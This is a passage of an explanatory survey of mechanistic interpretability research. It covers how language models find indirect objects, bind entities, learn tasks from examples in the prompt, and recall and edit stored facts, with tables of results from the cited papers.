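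The three-step algorithm did worse when tested. If the model ruled out repeated names, it should fail when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave", and in another version they mentioned Mary a third time.

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit |
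|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model performs worse but still favours "Mary", while the circuit's performance barely drops. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. The circuit's definition lets the duplicate-token heads receive information from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", so "John" is the only repeated name they can detect. In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. When the researchers restored ten connections from the second "Mary" while keeping all 26 heads, the circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62, below the model's 2.12. These results support the original description of what the heads do, but not the claim that together they carry out a simple rule about repeated names.

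Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers might keep the model from being overconfident. According to the later paper *Copy Suppression* (2023), these heads respond to the name movers' output. Replacing that output with activations from a sentence with unrelated names stopped the negative heads from attending more to "Mary" than to "John". This accounts for some of the model's self-repair, because ablating the name movers also removes the input that makes the negative heads lower the score of "Mary".

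Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that, in the larger GPT-2 Medium, about 78% of the circuit's most important heads also belong to a circuit for another task, about the colours of objects.

But models don't always use the same heads for the same task. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer to the last token. They replaced the heads' outputs at that token with those from a prompt with a different right answer, and counted a set as sufficient if the model switched to that answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed two each. Ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their seeds all reached 91–99% accuracy, but the smallest sets they found ranged from one head to five.

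The differences between runs were often large, although the 90% cutoff exaggerates small ones by excluding a set of heads that succeeds 89% of the time. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. The best head's share of prompts can also change during training. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, it fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

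*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) still considers the 2022 circuit for finding indirect objects the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, partly because people worked out the role of each group of heads by hand. It warns that other models and tasks may not divide so neatly into groups. The circuit remains a good account of many heads in one small model, but not a general description of how language models find indirect objects.

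### Binding

The names task requires the model only to choose between two people. Most texts also require it to track which property belongs to whom, which researchers call binding. If a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives, even though the prompt contains both names and both countries. The weights can't contain this pairing, because the prompt could have put Bob in France instead.

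Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of both members of a pair:

$$\begin{aligned} x_{\text{Alice}} &= f(\text{Alice}) + b_1, & x_{\text{France}} &= g(\text{France}) + c_1 \\ x_{\text{Bob}} &= f(\text{Bob}) + b_2, & x_{\text{Thailand}} &= g(\text{Thailand}) + c_2 \end{aligned}$$

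To answer a question about Bob, the model would select the country whose label matches Bob's. The labels depend on the order of the pairs, not on the names or countries, so averaging over many prompts estimates the difference $b_2 - b_1$. Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the vector for the first person and subtracted it from the vector for the second, which should swap their labels. They did the same for the countries. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B then gave the answer supported by the text.

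| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Exchanging one set of label vectors made the model pair each person with the wrong country, and exchanging both sets restored the original pairs. This is strong evidence that the model uses these vectors, because two changes that merely disrupted it would not cancel out.

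The labels also work across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in prompts with three pairs and replaced them with labels estimated from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and 33% for guessing. Labels from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. The method worked better in larger models, but on one question-answering task the model bound its entities in a different way.

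Two labels have to be far enough apart to be useful. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one label close to the other, accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is what guessing between two countries would give. They did not identify the attention heads that compare labels.

### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined how a model uses such labels to retrieve an answer. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. The researchers concluded that the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second, then finds the answer in two steps. It uses the labels of the character and container in the question to find the label of the right drink, and uses that label to find the drink itself.

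In each step, called a lookback, the model copies a label to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, next to information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model will need that information. An attention head there uses the pointer in its query to find the matching address among the keys, then copies the information stored beside it. An induction head also finds a token by matching information that an earlier head wrote there, but its query encodes the current token rather than a copied label.

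The best evidence comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues that used two prompts, each with its own story. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In the other story, the characters appear in the opposite order with new drinks, and the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second prompt and patched it into the original. When they patched it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the answer. When they patched it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which neither prompt would produce by itself. At those layers, the vector must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

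A similar experiment used stories that state whether one character can see what the other does. When the original story said the character could not see and the story used for patching said they could, patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only up to about layer 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were patched. This is expected if the model uses a lookback, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched.

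Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain only its successes. The stories also had only two characters, so "first" and "second" were enough to identify everything in them.

### Three ways to retrieve an entity

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that position was no longer enough. Their method is easiest to see with a shorter list:

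- Original prompt: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Other prompt: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They patched the last token's vector from the other prompt into the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the vector encodes:

| What the vector encodes | New answer | Reason |
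|---|---|---|
| Position: "the second pair" | jam | Joe and jam are second in the original |
| Word: "whatever goes with Ann" | ale | Ann loves ale in the original |
| Direct pointer: "the token pie" | pie | pie also appears in the original |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism dominated near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the correct one, so the model seems to encode middle positions only approximately. This would fit Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse similar labels, although they tested much shorter lists.

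The other mechanisms make up for some of this imprecision, and which of them matters more depends on word order. The lexical mechanism dominates for "What does Tim love?", because Tim comes before tea in the text and the vector at "tea" can therefore include information about Tim. The reflexive mechanism dominates for "Who loves tea?", because the vector at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which comes later, so the model can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea".

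A direct pointer to "pie" is easy to confuse with the answer "pie" itself. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the original prompt. If the vector already held the answer, patching it at the same layer would have made the model output "cod". It did not, but patching one layer later did.

They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each entity $i$ in the list:

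$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}} \, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}} \, [i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}} \, [i = i_R]$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places in the list that the three mechanisms indicate, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider for middle positions, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with position. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions for held-out combinations of positions scored 0.95 against Gemma's probabilities after patching. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every entity the same probability.

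The same general pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so the mixture is unlikely to be specific to one model. The formula describes which entity a model retrieves, but not which heads retrieve it.

### Long texts

In a long document, the relevant sentence may be thousands of tokens away. Researchers often test for this by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long text on other subjects and asking about it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) used this test to find retrieval heads, which copy the needle into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes how to score them. A head gets credit for a token of the needle if it attends to that token more than to any other while the model is writing the same token. Its score is the share of the needle that it copies in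 this way, averaged over many tests:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. If the needle has ten different tokens and the head copies seven of them, it scores 0.7.

The score shows only that the head attended to the right token at the right time, but researchers need to intervene on the head to show that it supplied the token. Some methods save memory by discarding parts of the stored context, and the 2024 study attributes their factual errors to the loss of retrieval heads. It also found that models trained further for longer texts or for chat used the same retrieval heads as the original model.

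At most positions, a head may have nothing useful to copy. But its attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how this works. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them:

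$$q_i \cdot k_1 = \lVert q_i \rVert \, \lVert k_1 \rVert \cos\theta$$

The first token's key vector is unusually short, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so its attention score is still high. Its value vector is short too, so a head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token adds very little to the residual stream.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attention sinks prevent a model from mixing information too much. If every head in every layer averaged information from many positions, the vectors at different positions would become more and more alike, and the information specific to each position would be lost. They support this with theory and with experiments on how context length and depth affect the sinks. A large weight in an attention map therefore doesn't mean that a lot of information has moved,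 since that also depends on the value vector.

Models have also tended to use information in the middle of a long text less well than information near the beginning or end, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". One possible cause is that models track middle positions less precisely, as they did in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists. To test longer texts, the researchers put filler sentences between the entities in a task about the contents of boxes, and patched Gemma-2-2B as before. As the filler grew, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but was stronger in the second half.

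If both mechanisms fail in the same part of a text, the model has little other means of finding the right entity there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and the padding experiment is weak evidence for it because it involved one small model and one artificial task. All nine models in their study date from 2024, so the results don't show whether models released in 2026 still have this weakness.

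## How a prompt's examples set the task

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model will usually continue with "slow". The prompt contains no instruction to give opposites, so the model has to get the task from the two examples, while its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning. The examples show the output format, here a single English word after an arrow. They can also pick out a task the model already knows from training, such as giving a word's opposite.

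Other prompts require a rule that the model is unlikely to have encountered. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, used prompts like "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the model has to infer the rule that assigns a letter to each pair of numbers.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) tested which features of a prompt's examples matter by replacing their labels with random ones. Accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the format all mattered more than correct labels. The models therefore can't have been learning the rule for those tasks from the input-label pairs.

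### Function vectors

If the examples pick out a known task, the activations should encode which task it is. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in four steps:

1. They collected many prompts for one task, such as opposites, and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. They then averaged each head's output over the prompts. Since the words differ from prompt to prompt, the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
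2. They shuffled the answers in the examples ("hot → small, big → cold") and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. Heads that did most to restore the right answer, averaged over all tasks, got the highest scores.
3. They added up the averages for the highest-scoring heads. The result is the function vector for task $t$:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

4. They added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers, and checked the model's answer.

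Here $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$, and $A$ is the same small set of heads for every task. $A$ contains 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
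|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only the queries that each model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that success the vector recovers. On 34 other tasks with no examples, the vector reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

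Examples with shuffled, incorrect answers still raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 39.1%. They show the format and the kind of answer expected, which is enough to infer some tasks. For example, a list of capital cities strongly suggests that the task is to name a country's capital. Shuffled examples also improved accuracy when the vector was present, so the vector doesn't supply everything that examples do.

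A related method takes the whole residual stream at one layer instead of the outputs of selected heads. Researchers call the result a task vector, after *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). When Todd and colleagues tried a similar average of the residual stream in GPT-J, accuracy was 79.5% on prompts with shuffled examples but only 9.5% on prompts with no examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if using it gives clearly higher accuracy than a prompt with no examples and comes close to the accuracy of a prompt with examples.

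A function vector seems to trigger a computation in later layers that produces the answer, rather than just raising the scores of suitable words. The vectors do favour such words when converted directly into token scores: the one for capital cities favours "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for opposites favours "lesser" and "counterpart". But when Todd and colleagues built other vectors that matched the probabilities of the top 100 tokens, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capital cities and from 48.2% to 4.8% for opposites. The original vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers.

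Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item in a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in a list with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples. For translating the last word into French, the same method reached only 6%, compared with 45% with examples.

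### How the examples combine

Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides what each example contributes. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each prompt, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. They also computed a vector for each example by letting the last token attend to only one example at a time. A weighted sum of the example vectors came close to the vector for the whole prompt (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925) and recovered most of that vector's effect on the model's answers.

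The weights depend partly on how informative each example is. If the task is to write words in capitals, "USA → USA" also fits plain copying, whereas "cat → CAT" does not. The heads attended more to unambiguous examples even when the researchers blocked attention between examples, and the effect was stronger when they allowed it.

Among the heads that responded to the examples in the number tasks, Wang found "writers", which supported the right letter, and "cancellers", which suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three Pythia models and two families of rules. In one case, removing both groups left the average preference for the right letter almost unchanged, so testing them only together could have led someone to conclude that neither mattered. The roles also depend on the task. A group of cancellers from one number task supported the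 right answer when the task was to give opposites.

### Task and format in larger models

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors still worked when they changed the layout of the prompts or put the query word into an ordinary sentence. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made larger changes to the prompts and tested four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They found that function vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

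They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation, whatever the format, and summed those outputs into "concept vectors". In each model, at most one of the ten best heads of this kind was also among the ten best function-vector heads. The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added each type of vector for opposites to Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt mixed opposites with French translation and ended in "salty →".

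| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

A function vector therefore encodes something like "opposites, as a multiple-choice answer" rather than opposites in general. But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a task already in the prompt but couldn't introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of head work together or the concept heads are only a backup.

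### Induction heads or function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are the main mechanism of in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This shows how much a model benefits from earlier text, but not whether it can do a task from examples.

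In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the heads' outputs with their mean values and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In their initial tests, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more.

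Induction heads and function-vector heads are hard to separate, because function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

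The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers but selected induction heads by where they attend. Testing the heads on tasks not used to select them reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Even so, the result is good evidence that ordinary induction heads are not the main mechanism for familiar word tasks in these models.

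Induction heads matter more when the model has no familiar task to recognize. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on invented token sequences. Without their induction heads, the models predicted at chance level, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models that gain layers during training or reuse the same layers depend more on induction heads than a standard model does. In all three kinds of model, though, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with examples more than removing induction heads did.

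### Two routes for copying

An induction head that copies one token at a time can't easily translate a word, since the translation may have a different number of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type, the concept induction head, which copies whole words. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the model repeats the word, a token induction head attends to "w", the next token. A concept induction head attends to the end of the word and also raises the probability of "ax", which comes one step later.

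In Llama 2 7B, ablating concept heads made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and opposites, but not at copying nonsense. Ablating token heads impaired the copying of nonsense but not the other tasks. Either type of head was enough to copy English words. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, but the results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

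Feucht and colleagues also compared concept heads with function-vector heads. They patched the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language but not the word being translated. By analogy, in an antonym prompt ending in "fast →", function-vector heads would supply "opposite" and concept heads "fast". In each of the two Llama models, however, one head scored highest on both the concept and function-vector measures, so the division is not complete.

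### Recognition, Bayesian inference and gradient descent

These experiments identify components, and there are several general theories of what kind of learning those components perform. The simplest is task recognition, in which the examples only select something the model learned in training. It predicts that a few examples are enough for familiar tasks, that wrong labels do little harm if the task remains recognisable, and that new rules are hard to learn. The random-label results and function vectors both support it in pretrained models.

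The Bayesian theory, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows for uncertainty about the task. The model's prediction is an average over possible tasks:

$$p(y \mid x, E) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid E), \qquad p(t \mid E) \propto p(t)\, p(E \mid t)$$

Here $E$ is the set of examples, $x$ the query and $p(t)$ the probability of task $t$ before any examples. In the number prompt above, Wang gives "A" as the right answer because the rule was "A if the sum is above 7". But "A if the second number is above 3" also fits all four examples and gives "B". Wang's other two rules in this family don't fit. If all four rules were equally likely beforehand, an ideal learner would give "A" a probability of ½. If the sum rule had been three times as likely as the second-number rule, the probability would be ¾. So the smallest model's 54.6% accuracy on this family seems less poor, since some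 prompts don't determine the answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that in-context learning should be efficient on familiar kinds of task but inherit the assumptions of the training data. The Bayesian theory would also explain why models attend less to ambiguous examples, because an example that fits two tasks equally well doesn't change the odds between them. This attention pattern is only indirect support for the theory, since other methods of weighing examples would also favour informative ones.

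The third theory is that the forward pass itself carries out gradient descent, not on the model's real weights but on a small implicit model encoded in the activations. Take an implicit model that predicts $y = wx$ and starts with $w = 0$. One gradient step on the squared error over $N$ examples changes its prediction for a query $x$ to

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (x \, x_i) \, y_i$$

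where $\eta$ is the step size. This has the form of an attention head without softmax, with $x$ as the query, each $x_i$ as a key and each $y_i$ as a value. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query 3 and a step size of 0.4, the result is 6, as it should be. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that this is the best a single layer of such attention can do on linear problems of this sort.

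The evidence for the gradient theory comes mainly from transformers that researchers trained only on regression problems or whose weights they set by hand. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that such evidence shows what a transformer can do, not what a language model learns from ordinary text. At LLaMA-7B's size, one of the hand-built designs would need over 99.99% of the weights in its query and key matrices to be zero, but LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far denser.

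Shen and colleagues also compared giving LLaMA-7B examples in a prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples and testing it without them in the prompt. The two methods favoured different tokens, and prompting was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The order of the examples also affected prompting much more than fine-tuning, whereas order has no effect on gradient descent when it uses all the examples at once.

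This rules out a general equivalence between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against a hidden gradient step, because Shen and colleagues could only test updates to the whole model or to one layer's value matrix, and they trained for 200 passes over the examples rather than a few steps. The effect of order is also a problem for the simplest Bayesian theory. If the examples are independent, $p(E \mid t)$ is a product of one probability per example, so their order should not matter.

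Newer versions of the gradient theory make narrower claims. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts that contain earlier attempts at a task and their scores. They prove that attention can weight the attempts as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In pretrained models, they find that attention weights correlate strongly with the scores. This correlation is compatible with the theory but could have other causes.

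A model may also use more than one method. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two separate circuits, one that generalises induction by gathering statistics from the prompt and one that combines the evidence into a task vector. Both can handle new tasks, but the second only under much stricter conditions. Function vectors suggest that language models have something like the second circuit, but researchers have not yet traced it all the way from the examples to the answer.

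## How stored facts are recalled

The examples in a prompt can show a model that its task is to name a country's capital, but the name itself has to come from the weights. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts.

### MLP layers as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading an MLP layer as a memory with one entry per neuron:

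$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key $k_i$ is the pattern in neuron $i$'s input weights, and the value $v_i$ is the vector of output weights that the neuron adds to the residual stream. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.) A neuron whose key matched "Space Needle" and whose value raised the score of "Seattle" would by itself store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

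The researchers tested this reading on a 16-layer model with 65,536 neurons. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked a graduate student to look for patterns. Every neuron had at least one. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows. The test was lenient, though, because a pattern had to occur in only three of the 25 passages and one person judged each neuron.

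Each neuron's value can be converted into token scores, and its top token compared with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers and matched up to 3.5% of the time above them. That is far more than chance, but most neurons still don't directly predict the next word. A typical input activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every neuron in it. So the layer usually adds up hundreds of partial contributions instead of looking up one entry.

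One neuron per fact would also waste weights. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), language models store facts at the best rate information theory allows, which earlier accounts of fact storage fail to explain. The paper gives a formula for setting an MLP's weights that achieves the same scaling, and the resulting MLPs can recall facts inside a transformer. This proves that facts can be stored this efficiently, but trained models may use a different method.

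### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed facts through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They describe three stages:

1. **Enrichment.** At "Music", the last token of the subject, early MLP layers add many things associated with Beats Music to the residual stream.
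2. **Transfer of the relation.** Attention heads bring information about "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** In higher layers, attention heads at the last token attend to "Music" and extract "Apple".

One test for enrichment converts the vector at the subject's last token into token scores and measures what share of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

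When a language model recalls a fact about a subject, information from the other words in the prompt reaches the last token before information from the subject does. "Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" showed this by preventing the last token from attending to certain words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and did so in later layers.

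The evidence for extraction is less complete. In GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, and in the output of at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads must have selected it from among many other associations. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped the subject directly to the answer, which suggests that attention heads store some facts too.

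The roles of attention and MLP layers in recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important for recall in GPT models but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to look for where facts are stored. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". They then restored one vector from the normal run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" this recovered.

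Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP modules in the middle layers store the facts. But the vector at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers added, so restoring it shows where the information is during the forward pass, not which weights supplied it.

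### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test the weights directly, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP layer. ROME also treats the layer as a memory, but its key $k$ is the list of all the neuron activations at the subject's last token, and its value $v$ is the vector the layer then outputs. A fact so stored corresponds to a pattern across all the neurons rather than to any one of them.

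Suppose the goal is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first averages the neuron activations over several texts ending in "Space Needle", which gives the key $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it updates the output matrix $W$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

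The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it in the formula changes their outputs as little as possible. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$, so the layer now gives the new output for the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they created for this purpose. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one, for the edited prompt and for paraphrases of it. The last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

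| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. However, the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change its completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

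ROME worked best, on average, at the middle layers and at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that they had located the facts.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

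These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for success on paraphrases and effects on similar subjects, in GPT-2 XL, and on a second dataset. Tracing was hardly more useful when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

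Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. If so, ROME's success shows only that a layer can store a fact, not that it stored the fact before the edit. Their result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the layers identified by causal tracing store the fact, though causal tracing may still be right about where information is during recall.

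### Storage across many layers

More recent work suggests that there may be no single layer where a fact is recalled. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sequence of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers and, in the skipped layers, substituted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact.

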